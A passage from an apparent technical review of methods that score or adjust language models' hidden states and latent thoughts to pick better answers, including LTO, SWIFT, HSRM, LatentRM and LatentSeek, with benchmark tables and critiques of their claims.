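| LTO | 38.5 | 30.5 | 53.8 | 51.7 | 29.9 |

LTO scores highest on every dataset. It adds 5.9 points on GSM8K but only about 2 on each of SVAMP, CommonsenseQA and MBPP. MBPP has 483 test problems, so the gain there is about ten more problems solved. The LRM-weighted vote is only 0.1 to 1.0 points behind LTO, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the scorer rather than the exact rule for using its scores.

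The comparison also favours LTO because the LRM learned from thousands of labelled attempts, while none of the rivals without the LRM had any such training. The table shows that a trained scorer beats untrained ones, but not that hidden states are the best thing to train a scorer on.

More surprisingly, LTO does better when Huginn makes fewer passes through its loop. LTO reached 43.4% on GSM8K with 16 passes, compared with 37.8% with the full 32 passes and a retrained scorer. The accuracy of a single attempt barely changed (33.3% with 16 passes and 32.6% with 32). Du and colleagues found that extra passes make the attempts less varied, which they tentatively attribute to overthinking. A more mundane explanation is that the loop is working as designed, and more passes give it more time to settle in the same state whatever noise it started from. LTO can't gain anything by choosing among 20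 attempts if they all end up the same.

### Good trajectories or easy questions?

A scorer that only recognised easy questions could still have a high AUC, but it would be useless for LTO, because all 20 attempts at a question would get the same score.

The accuracy gains rule out the extreme version of this. Picking at random among the attempts would, on average, do no better than a single attempt. LTO did better, so the LRM must be able to rank attempts at the same question to some extent.

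SVAMP allows a more precise test because Du and colleagues counted how many of its 1,000 test problems had 20 attempts that were all wrong, all right or mixed. The scorer can only make a difference on the mixed problems. With 16 passes, 437 problems were always right and 136 were mixed. LTO's overall accuracy was 56.0%, so it got about $560 - 437 = 123$ of the mixed problems right, or 90%. A single attempt got 50.3% overall, which works out at 66 of the mixed problems, or 49%. The paper gives the counts and accuracies but doesn't make this calculation, and the single-attempt figures are approximate if those attempts were separate from the 20.

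| Passes | Always wrong | Always right | Mixed | Mixed problems right with LTO | Mixed problems right with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 427 | 437 | 136 | 123 (90%) | 66 (49%) |
| 24 | 446 | 468 | 86 | 81 (94%) | 47 (55%) |
| 32 | 454 | 486 | 60 | 53 (88%) | 31 (52%) |

This is much better evidence for the LRM than its AUC. On SVAMP at least, the LRM usually picks a correct answer when there is one. The overall gain looks small only because so few problems have both correct and incorrect answers to choose between.

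The LRM may still be checking answers instead of judging the reasoning. Since it reads the whole attempt, it could have learned what the right answer to a familiar kind of problem looks like. It would still be a good scorer, but this would weaken the claim that Huginn's own latent thoughts carry the signal. The SVAMP figures also can't be applied to the other datasets. There are no matching counts for GSM8K, so it is unclear whether LTO's 5.9-point gain there is most of the available improvement or only a fraction.

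Kirin addressed the difficulty problem directly, again with a probe on the first 48 tokens of Ouro-RLTT's attempts. Across a further 1,164 logic questions, hidden states alone predicted success about as well as simple measures of difficulty did. The hidden states gave an AUC of 0.683, while the model's confidence in its tokens, combined with facts about the question such as its length and required proof depth, gave 0.681. Using everything together gave 0.734, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true improvement could have been zero.

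Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same question. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with only 52% for the confidence and question features. Difficulty can't explain the probe's result, since both attempts answer the same question, but how early each attempt commits to an answer may largely explain it. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong attempt committed first in 78% of cases. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. A simple classifier that used the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is indistinguishable from chance.

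These results are weaker than LTO's on SVAMP, but the task was harder because Kirin's probe predicted how an unfinished attempt would turn out, while the LRM scores finished ones. The LRM's task is the relevant one for choosing among finished attempts, but Kirin's test is more informative about whether the model's latent thoughts show early on if the reasoning is going well.

### Why the label-free scores fail on Huginn

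The Chain-of-Embedding scores of Wang and colleagues are the closest thing to LTO without labels. They use the path that an answer's averaged hidden state takes through the layers, $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L$. Let $M_l$ be the distance from $h_l$ to $h_{l+1}$ and $A_l$ the angle between those two vectors. Let $M$ and $A$ be the distance and angle between the two ends of the path, $h_0$ and $h_L$. The first score is

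$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_l}{M} - \frac{A_l}{A}\right).$$

A path scores well if it wanders a long way relative to the distance between its ends and doesn't turn much. Wang and colleagues motivate this by analogy with human thinking, where they associate right answers with slower, more deliberate thought. The weakness of CoE-R is that one unusually large distance or angle can swamp everything else. Their second score is meant to be steadier. It treats each step as an arrow of length $M_l$ pointing in direction $A_l$, averages the arrows, and measures the length of the result:

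$$\text{CoE-C} = \left|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} M_l\, e^{iA_l}\right|.$$

If every $A_l$ were the same, the arrows would line up and the angles would have no effect, so CoE-C mostly measures distance. The distance term alone performed about as well as CoE-C in several of Wang and colleagues' tests.

On seven ordinary models, CoE-C had an average AUC of 0.75 for maths, compared with 0.66 for the best of ten other label-free methods. It averaged between 0.63 and 0.65 for reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension. CoE-R was more erratic. For Qwen1.5-7B on maths, its AUC was 0.38, so wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones, while CoE-C reached 0.77.

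None of this carried over to Huginn, where CoE-R and CoE-C did little or no better than picking an attempt at random. On GSM8K, CoE-R raised accuracy by 0.4 points and CoE-C lowered it by 0.2. On GSM-Symbolic, both lowered it slightly. The SVAMP counts also show no gain if the same attempts lie behind both sets of results, which seems likely because the single-attempt and majority-vote figures match. Of the 60 mixed problems, CoE-R got 24 right and CoE-C got 30, compared with 31 for a single attempt.

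One likely reason is again question difficulty, because Wang and colleagues measured AUC across different questions. Another is that Huginn's loop isn't much like a stack of layers. Its path begins at random noise instead of the word embeddings an ordinary model starts from, so the path's length may depend a good deal on the random starting point. Wang and colleagues also used an ordinary model to decide the direction of each score, and that direction may not be right for a loop.

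### Larger gains on ordinary models

Du and colleagues found much larger gains from LTO on models without a loop than on Huginn. Some of their results with 20 attempts follow, as percentages. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and dataset | One attempt | Majority vote | LTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, GSM8K | 12.4 | 20.9 | 25.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 30.6 | 41.7 | 53.4 |
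| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 36.8 | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 26.7 | 33.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA | 26.8 | 27.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B, MATH | 55.2 | 55.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, GPQA | 34.7 | 36.8 | 49.0 |

The paper's headline improvement of 103% is for OLMo on GSM8K. A majority vote, which needs no scorer or labels, achieves two thirds of that improvement and about four fifths of Mistral's improvement on GSM8K. The Llama-2-13B and Qwen-3-4B results are more impressive because LTO does much better than voting for those models.

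Qwen's 14-point gain on GPQA is the most striking, but also the one to treat most cautiously, because GPQA has only a few hundred questions and Du and colleagues don't explain how they divided them between training and testing the LRM. Llama-3-8B gained only about 4 points on the same benchmark.

The ordinary models also had a different source of variety. The worked example in the prompt changed with each attempt, so their 20 attempts are responses to 20 different prompts. Some examples probably help more than others, and the LRM may partly be selecting the attempts that had a helpful one. That is useful, but it is closer to choosing a prompt than to choosing a line of thought. The varied prompts also help to explain why ordinary models gained more than Huginn, whose attempts at a question tend to be nearly identical, so the larger gains don't show that ordinary models have better latent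 thoughts.

### Transfer between datasets

Huginn still did better with LTO than without it when the LRM had been trained on a different dataset. Even an LRM trained on CommonsenseQA helped with maths. A single LRM trained on all the datasets did about as well as the specialised ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the LRM may be learning basic features of latent thinking that different domains share, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown transfer to every kind of task.

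This is more encouraging than the poor transfer that Orgad and colleagues found with their probes. The two findings aren't necessarily in conflict, because LTO benefits from any scorer that ranks attempts a little better than chance. Bad attempts might also share superficial signs across domains, such as repetition or failure to give an answer. A scorer could learn those signs from CommonsenseQA and use them on maths without measuring the quality of the reasoning. Du and colleagues didn't test for this.

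LTO uses the GSM8K scorer on GSM-Symbolic, which is a nearer kind of transfer. Huginn gained 4 points on this benchmark. LTO beat a majority vote by only 0.5 points for OLMo and 1.4 points for Llama-2-7B, much less than on GSM8K.

### What it costs

Scoring an attempt takes almost no time compared with generating one. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the LRM takes about 0.013 seconds and the model 8.5. Du and colleagues therefore describe the extra computation for LTO as negligible, which is true if one was going to sample 20 attempts anyway. Compared with answering once, LTO with 20 attempts takes about 20 times the computation. Running the attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. LTO can also use fewer attempts, and the researchers report a substantial gain from just two.

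Training the LRM also takes little compute. Even the scorer that covers all the datasets took only 6.1 hours on one GPU and used about 10 gigabytes of memory. That time almost certainly excludes generating the labelled attempts, which for GSM8K alone would take Huginn about 410 hours if it produced them one after another. Batching would cut this a lot, but collecting the data is still likely to take far more compute than training on it.

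### A guarantee that rarely applies

Du and colleagues say that LTO comes with a theoretical guarantee. They compare it with an ideal version that has a perfect scorer, one that gives 1 to every correct trajectory and 0 to every incorrect one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between the LRM's score and the perfect score on any of the sampled trajectories. They prove that the two versions' chances of a correct answer differ by at most

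$$\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\beta}}.$$

The proof first bounds the KL divergence between the two versions of the selection probabilities, which is at most $2\varepsilon/\beta$ when each score is off by at most $\varepsilon$. It then uses Pinsker's inequality to convert this into a bound on the difference between the probabilities.

Two probabilities of success can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee is uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ is less than $\beta/4$. This requires every score to be within 0.025 of the true value at $\beta = 0.1$, the largest value tried, and within 0.00025 at $\beta = 0.001$. The real LRM's errors are much larger. It classifies 82% of attempts correctly on GSM8K, and with a cut-off of 0.5, each misclassified attempt has an error of at least 0.5. One such attempt among the 20 makes the bound at least 4.5 at $\beta = 0.1$.

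The three attempts from the worked example show how loose the bound is. Suppose the attempt that scored 0.9 is correct and the other two are wrong. The largest error is then 0.6, and the bound at $\beta = 0.1$ is 4.9. LTO picks the correct attempt 95% of the time, and the perfect scorer would do so more than 99.9% of the time, so the real difference is about 0.05. A more careful version of the same proof would halve the bound to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\beta}$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ even that would fall below 1, the largest possible difference, only if every error were below 0.1.

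Du and colleagues argue that $\varepsilon$ is small in practice because the LRM's AUC is high, but a high AUC doesn't imply a small $\varepsilon$. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a scorer that gave 0.51 to every correct attempt and 0.49 to every wrong one would have a perfect AUC and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.49. That scorer would be useless for LTO at large $\beta$, even though it would work perfectly for best-of-N.

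Raising $\beta$ makes the guarantee's condition easier to meet but the guarantee less useful. At $\beta = 1$, the errors only need to stay below 0.25, but if half the attempts are correct, even a perfect scorer would pick a correct one just 73% of the time. The guarantee would then ensure only that LTO comes somewhere near this fairly weak target, and it never ensures that LTO will beat a single attempt.

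Aminian and colleagues use a less strict measure of error for the same kind of selection. Their measure is close to the average squared error over all responses when selection is weak, and moves towards the largest squared error as selection approaches best-of-N. Unlike LTO's guarantee, it accounts for a single bad score mattering more as selection gets stronger. Their analysis also depends on coverage, meaning that the original model must produce good responses often enough for some to be among the samples.

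### When every attempt is wrong

The first limit Du and colleagues acknowledge is that LTO returns a wrong answer when every sampled attempt is wrong. This happened often on SVAMP, where even a perfect scorer choosing among 32 attempts would have reached only 54.6%. LTO reached 53.9%, so a better LRM could have gained at most seven more problems. Any progress beyond that on this dataset has to come from better attempts. Du and colleagues suggest using the LRM's scores as a reward in training, which would change the model itself.

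They also point out that the LRM predicts only correctness, not safety or helpfulness. Nobody has yet shown that Huginn's latent thoughts differ between safe and unsafe answers, or between helpful and unhelpful ones. Extending LTO to such qualities would require new labels, and most of these qualities have no answer key that could be used to generate labels automatically.

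## SWIFT and LatentRM: hidden-state scorers compared with text reward models

LTO's results left open whether a scorer works better from hidden states than from text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this on ordinary models that write out their reasoning. They compared SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique), a tiny hidden-state scorer, with six text reward models of roughly 7 to 13 billion weights each. They also fine-tuned one of the six on the same answers SWIFT learned from, the kind of control missing from the work on Huginn.

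### How SWIFT scores an answer

Guo and colleagues first tested whether Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states could be used to tell its right answers to MATH problems from its wrong ones. They averaged one layer's hidden states over all the tokens in each answer, compressed each average to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier to the results. The classifier was about 80% accurate whichever layer they used. The model gets about 47% of MATH problems right in one attempt, so a classifier that labelled every answer as wrong would be about 53% accurate.

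The classifier's similar results across layers are slightly odd if it is detecting good reasoning. In the earliest layers, hidden states are close to the word embeddings, so their average mostly reflects which words and symbols the answer contains. Because the answers came from different problems, a classifier could do quite well by recognising the harder topics.

SWIFT reads all the layers at once and lets some tokens count more than others. For token $t$, it joins the hidden states from every layer into one long vector $h_t$. Two weighted sums of that vector then give a gate $g_t$ and a reward $r_t$, and the score $R$ for the whole answer is the gated average of the rewards:

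$$g_t = \sigma(w_g \cdot h_t + b_g), \qquad r_t = w_r \cdot h_t + b_r, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

The weights $w_g$ and $w_r$ and the constants $b_g$ and $b_r$ are all that SWIFT has to learn. Suppose an answer consists of the three tokens "x", "=" and "5":

| Token | Gate | Reward | Gate × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| = | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
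| Total | 1.2 | | 3.6 |

The score is 3.6/1.2 = 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of being correct. A plain average of the rewards would be about 1.2, or 76%.

For Llama-3.1-8B, $h_t$ contains 4,096 numbers from each of 32 layers and the embedding layer, so the two sums need about 270,000 weights. SWIFT was almost as accurate with only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32, averaging 74.5% over three maths datasets, compared with 74.6% with all the layers. Removing the gate had a larger effect, lowering average accuracy on MATH from 57.5% to 54.8%.

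In the examples Guo and colleagues print, the tokens with the largest effects are mostly numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer" and "boxed", and the end-of-turn marker. SWIFT therefore seems to get much of its signal from the point where the model states its answer, as Orgad and colleagues' probes did.

### SWIFT against text reward models

Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions from each dataset, with eight answers to each question labelled right or wrong. They tested it with best-of-N selection on 500 other questions. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B) and over selection from 4, 16 and 64 answers. Eurus-7B is the text reward model they fine-tuned.

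| Dataset | Best of the six text models | Eurus-7B as released | Eurus-7B after fine-tuning | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 85.4 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra questions) | 70.2 | 46.5 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Imbue (understanding code) | 62.4 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 72.0 | 72.0 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

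SWIFT has the highest average on every dataset. On MATH, a single attempt averages 45.7%. SWIFT adds nearly 12 points to that, and the best text model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, adds about 7. Some text models lose accuracy as the number of attempts grows, which lowers their averages.

SWIFT had an advantage over the released text models because it was trained on the same datasets and on data from the models it was grading. The fine-tuned Eurus is a fairer comparison. Fine-tuning closed about four fifths of the gap between Eurus and SWIFT on AQuA-RAT, slightly more on GSM8K and nearly all of it on CoinFlip. Much of SWIFT's lead on those datasets therefore came from suitable training data, which a text model can also use. The remaining differences on GSM8K and CoinFlip are too small to mean much with 500 test questions.

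Fine-tuning helped less with code and common sense, and on MATH it made almost no difference. SWIFT beat the fine-tuned Eurus on MATH for every model and every number of attempts, so its lead is unlikely to be luck. But the fine-tuning was fairly light. To save resources, Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They also trained Eurus on pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same problem, so it could not be trained on problems where all eight answers were right or all were wrong, while SWIFT could. A more thorough fine-tuning, or a stronger starting model, might have narrowed the gap. The main comparison also leaves out majority voting, which did well on ordinary models in Du and colleagues' experiments.

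SWIFT's advantage over text reward models is much clearer in efficiency than in accuracy. It has less than 0.005% as many weights, and it scores an answer with orders of magnitude less time and computation. This saving is real because SWIFT scores hidden states that the reasoning model has to compute anyway to produce the answer. SWIFT's size is a little misleading, though, because it relies on that model's billions of weights to process the problem.

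How much training data SWIFT saves depends on how many models and tasks it has to cover. A text reward model can grade answers from any model, whereas SWIFT needs a new scorer for each one. Guo and colleagues also built a new training set for each dataset. Their six datasets and three models make 18 combinations, each with 48,000 labelled answers, for a total of 864,000, compared with 80,000 preference pairs in Skywork's training set. For one model on one task, SWIFT needs less data than most of its rivals, and Guo and colleagues report that it still performs reasonably well with far fewer than 6,000 questions.

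SWIFT also has a version for models whose hidden states are private. It reads the logits, the values that softmax turns into next-token probabilities. This version averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as Skywork and 4.7 points below the version that reads hidden states. Logits are weighted sums of the final hidden state's entries, so a linear scorer that reads them cannot use information found only in earlier layers. The drop suggests that this information improved the scores.

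SWIFT can also be combined with a text reward model. One way is to rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 across the attempts and average them. Another is to rank the attempts by each score and pick the one whose worse rank is best. These combinations improved accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but made little difference on MATH. Guo and colleagues think the gains arise because the two scorers catch different errors.

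### Does the text hold the same information?

A scorer that reads hidden states could outperform a text reward model because hidden states contain information missing from the text, or because they make the same information easier to extract. Li and Zhu (2026) provide relevant evidence in *HSRM*. Their hidden-state reward model, which has about 2 million weights, reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. They train it to score right answers above wrong answers to the same problem, so recognising easy problems doesn't help it.

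Li and Zhu tested HSRM on four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four maths benchmarks, using it to choose among eight attempts at each problem. It matched or beat EORM, a text-only scorer with 55 million weights, in 15 of the 16 combinations. In a separate comparison of inputs, a text-only scorer had an AUC of 0.519 on attempts at the same problem, which is barely better than guessing.

The text does contain useful information, however, because a larger text-only model can extract it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that sees only text, roughly tied with HSRM on GSM8K and beat it on the harder benchmarks, especially the AIME contest problems. A small text scorer has to work out the mathematics itself, while HSRM starts from vectors that a model of up to 14 billion weights has already computed. Hidden states therefore provide information about correctness for little extra computation,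 but this doesn't show that they contain information about correctness that can't be recovered from the text.

*ReProbe* (2025) grades individual steps in a similar way, but uses attention weights and logits as well as hidden states. Accurate predictions still provide little evidence of how a model represents correctness. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work, including SWIFT, had not identified how reward information is structured within the hidden states.

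### Sampling latent thoughts

SWIFT and HSRM read hidden states that accompany written reasoning. Coconut's latent thoughts have no accompanying text, so they are a more direct test of whether latent thoughts carry reward information. But Coconut is deterministic, so researchers first have to add randomness.

You and colleagues tried two ways of adding variety. The first is dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network on each run. Dropout is normally a training technique, and here it stays on while the model is thinking. The second adds random Gaussian noise to each latent thought, $h_t + \epsilon_t$, where the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every dimension. (This $\sigma$ is a number and has nothing to do with the logistic function.)

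They tested both on Coconut and two related systems. CODI learns to reason in latent thoughts by matching its hidden states to those of a version that writes out its steps. CoLaR compresses written reasoning into fewer latent thoughts by an adjustable factor. You et al. measured coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt. This is the accuracy a perfect scorer would reach.

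Dropout gave higher coverage than Gaussian noise at nearly every number of attempts. With both methods, coverage was highest when the attempts varied moderately, and it fell more with dropout when they varied too much. In two-dimensional plots, dropout pushed the thoughts in particular directions, while noise scattered them evenly around the original. You et al. suggest that this helps dropout on hard questions, where the thoughts that lead to a right answer tend to lie further from the original. The best settings depend on the model. You et al. recommend a noise level of 0.5 to 0.7 for systems built on GPT-2, but only 0.01 to 0.03 for those built on Llama-3.2-1B.

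The benefit also varies widely between systems. On GSM8K, 16 attempts raised coverage from 44.5% to 64.9% for Latent-SFT, but only from 37.5% to 39.7% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Render-of-Thought. Even a perfect scorer could therefore improve Render-of-Thought's accuracy only slightly by choosing among its attempts.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GTS*, tested whether the added randomness helps. They ran Coconut 32 times on each question and measured how much the best run raised or lowered the log-odds of the right answer's first token, compared with a run without noise. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the average change was 1.09. With a rate of 0.5 it was −0.87, so on average even the best of 32 runs was worse than the run without noise.

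Their alternative, the Gaussian Thought Sampler, is a small network that reads each hidden state and predicts what noise to add:

$$\tilde h_k = h_k + z_k, \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(h_k),\, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2(h_k))\big).$$

Here $h_k$ is the $k$-th thought, $\mu(h_k)$ is the average push in each dimension, and $\sigma(h_k)$ is how much the push varies. Wang, Bai and colleagues train the sampler by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mostly on whether the final answer is correct, and keep Coconut's own weights fixed. The sampler's average rise was 1.84, and with enough attempts it had the best coverage of the methods they tried. The average rise for fixed Gaussian noise was 0.34, but its standard deviation was 1, well above the range You and colleagues recommend for Coconut. That made it a weak baseline, and light dropout was a fairer one.

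The sampler also gives every latent thought a probability density, which the usual form of reinforcement learning needs and Coconut lacks. But training the sampler requires known answers, and higher coverage only helps if there is a way to pick out the correct attempt.

### How LatentRM scores latent thoughts

You et al. built LatentRM to choose between attempts. It is a copy of Coconut with an extra output that gives a score $r_t$ after each latent thought, based on the question and all the thoughts so far. An attempt's total score is the sum of its six step scores. Coconut here is a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, so LatentRM is about as large as the model whose attempts it scores.

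For LatentRM, a thought's label is the share of correct answers among 128 continuations that Coconut generates from it with dropout on. Labelling all six thoughts in each of eight attempts takes up to 6,144 continuations per question. This is far more work than SWIFT's labels require, although each continuation is short.

LatentRM learns by comparing attempts at the same question. At step $t$, a softmax turns the scores of the $N$ attempts into shares, and the loss rewards giving larger shares to the thoughts with better labels:

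$$p_{n,t} = \frac{e^{r_{n,t}}}{\sum_m e^{r_{m,t}}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{n,t} y_{n,t} \log p_{n,t}.$$

Here $r_{n,t}$ is the score of attempt $n$ at step $t$, and $y_{n,t}$ is its label. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the shares depend only on the gaps between scores. Raising every score on an easy question by the same amount therefore doesn't change the shares, so LatentRM has to learn what distinguishes one attempt from another.

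You et al. then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. GSM8K-Hard has the same kind of problems as GSM8K but with larger numbers. The last row comes from their separate test of Coconut without added randomness.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with LatentRM | 35.4 | 7.8 |
| Separate right-or-wrong loss for each thought | 33.5 | 7.4 |
| Labels from the final answer, without continuations | 30.7 | 6.0 |
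| Untrained scoring output | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.6 | 6.1 |
| One attempt with no randomness | 34.0 | 7.0 |

(The paper gives the number of attempts as 8 in one place and 32 in another.)

The full version of LatentRM beats a majority vote by 1.8 points on GSM8K, so it finds some signal in the latent thoughts. But it beats a single undisturbed attempt by only 1.4 points, or about 18 of the 1,319 test questions. In another test with four attempts per question, at least one attempt was correct on 46.7% of questions. LatentRM's accuracy was 34.5%, a gain of half a point, while a perfect scorer would have gained nearly 13.

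LatentRM performed much worse without the continuations, even though SWIFT and HSRM work well with labels from the final answer. This is probably because SWIFT and HSRM score finished answers, so the label describes the text being scored. LatentRM has to score a thought before the model has written anything. A good early thought can still lead to a wrong answer if dropout disturbs a later one, and averaging over 128 continuations removes most of that randomness.

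Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) independently had similar trouble in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, where they trained outcome and process reward models on Coconut's latent thoughts, using 10 continuations per thought. Their best result was 33.4% with 16 attempts, up from 31.1% with one, while coverage was 42.6%. They found that thoughts leading to right and wrong answers have very similar geometry. Coconut's training does nothing to separate the two, and they suggest changing it so that it does.

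LatentRM can also guide a beam search while the model is still thinking. The search extends each of a few partial attempts in several ways, then keeps only the highest-scoring ones before the next thought. Beam search did about as well as best-of-N on GSM8K, but worse on GSM8K-Hard. You et al. suspect that noisy scores at early steps discard attempts that would have turned out well. Best-of-N chooses only after each attempt has all six scores, so one bad score needn't rule out an attempt.

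Writing out the reasoning is still the better choice for a model as small as GPT-2. With a written chain of thought, GPT-2 gets 42.9% on GSM8K in one 0.4-second attempt, while Coconut takes 1.7 seconds to generate and score 32 attempts. You et al. say that Coconut with extra sampling outperforms written reasoning, but their figures show this only for coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Accuracy would match coverage only with a perfect scorer.

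### Moving a scorer to another model

All of these scorers need labels, and most are tied to one model. Wang, Vu and colleagues had to build their reward models from Coconut itself because, they say, only the model that produced a latent thought can interpret it. Text reward models aren't tied to one model in this way, but Liu and colleagues report that many still struggle when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

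Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a way to reuse a probe on a different model. They choose 300 example questions, called anchors, and run both models on them. Each model then describes a new piece of reasoning $x$ by how far its hidden states point away from those of each anchor:

$$R(x) = \big[\angle(g(x), g(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \angle(g(x), g(a_{300}))\big]$$

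where $g(x)$ joins the hidden states from all layers, $a_1$ to $a_{300}$ are the anchors, and $\angle$ is the angle between two vectors. The result is always a list of 300 angles in the same order, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on one model's lists can therefore read another's without any labels from the second model.

Bakker and Louizos tested this by predicting, after 128 tokens, whether a solution to a MATH problem would be correct. Ordinary probes trained on each model separately had an average AUC of 0.779. Probes carried over from another model reached 0.752, or 0.780 when the other labelled models were first used to pick the most transferable probe. Anchors seem to be essential, since in tests on other tasks, ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though the two models' hidden states are the same size.

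The method doesn't always work. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred MATH probe had an AUC of 0.524, while a probe trained on that model's own labels reached 0.785. The hidden states therefore contained reward information that the transferred probe did not detect.

It is also unclear whether transferred probes would help with best-of-N, which chooses among solutions to the same problem. The AUCs compare solutions to different problems, and a list of angles to 300 other maths problems may mostly reflect the type of problem, and therefore its difficulty.

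### Preferences and safety

Text reward models were first built to learn what people prefer, and the evidence for hidden-state scorers is much weaker on preferences. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained probes on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped model, to tell which of two chat replies a person had preferred. A linear probe was right 61.5% of the time and a small neural network 64.9%, compared with 51.8% for always picking the longer reply. These probes are weak even allowing for how often people disagree about such choices, which would keep an excellent scorer well below 100%.

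The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy. Its scorer read both replies together, and the test always put the preferred one first. When Kirin swapped the order, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%, because the scorer had mostly learned to favour the first reply. Averaging over both orders gives 64.7%. Scorers such as SWIFT and LatentRM can't have this order bias because they grade each attempt separately.

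Results on safety look better. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether Llama-Guard-3-8B, a text classifier, would label a model's reply unsafe. Ordinary probes had AUCs of 0.965 and 0.886 on two sets of prompts, and the best transferred probes averaged 0.864 and 0.836. However, because the probes are trained on the classifier's labels, they also learn its mistakes. They could reduce the compute needed for monitoring, but training them still requires a text model that can judge safety.

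*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses hidden states to improve a text reward model rather than replace it. In the deeper layers of the model being trained, replies with the same preference label have more similar hidden states than replies with different labels. The paper proposes giving the reward model these hidden states along with the text.

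## LatentSeek and LTPO: adjusting latent vectors while answering a question

The scorers described so far judge hidden states that a model has already produced. LatentSeek and LTPO (Latent Thought Policy Optimization) use a score to change the latent vectors separately for each question, and the model then answers from the changed vectors. Both leave the model's weights alone and take their reward from the model that is answering, so they need no separate scoring network, labels or verifier while they run. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) groups them with LTO as methods that work on latent states when the model answers, although LTO only selects among finished attempts.

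### How LatentSeek revises an answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, start from an ordinary written chain of thought. They take the last layer's hidden states, one for each token, and keep roughly the first 20%. These are the vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$ that LatentSeek changes, in a loop of three steps:

1. Turn each vector into its most likely token, and let the model continue writing from those tokens until it has a complete answer.
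2. Ask the same model to grade the result. Four prompts ask whether the final answer is correct, whether the calculations are right, whether the solution understood the problem and whether it is complete. The outcome is a reward $R$ between −1 and 0.
3. Stop if the reward passes a threshold or after ten updates. Otherwise, update the vectors and go back to step 1.

The update is the REINFORCE rule with vectors in place of weights:

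$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + \eta\, R(x)\, \nabla_{z_t} \log \pi(x_t \mid z_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $x$ is the whole answer and $x_t$ is its token at position $t$. The gradient is $w_{x_t} - \sum_v p_v w_v$, where $w_v$ is the output head's row of weights for token $v$ and $p_v$ is that token's probability. Since $R$ is never positive, LatentSeek only moves against this gradient, so each update makes the current tokens less likely until other tokens become more likely than some of them.

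The rule treats each vector as independent of its neighbours. Li and colleagues chose this to widen the search, because the first token would otherwise dominate, since every later token depends on it. The drawback is garbled text. One solution they print contains the words "down step two andLet" and still reaches the right answer. They take such cases as a sign that a model's best reasoning needn't resemble a person's. But changing neighbouring tokens independently might just produce nonsense, and the model might recover when it writes the other 80% of the answer normally.

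### Large gains where the answer format fails

Li and colleagues tested five models with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, using two answer formats. The models were asked to put the final answer in a box in one format, and to give their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, in the other. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the five models. Best-of-3 uses the same self-grading as LatentSeek.

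| Benchmark and format | One attempt | Best-of-3 | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, boxed | 73.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 61.6 | 62.0 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500, boxed | 60.8 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| MATH-500, JSON | 45.8 | 47.1 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2024, boxed | 4.0 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
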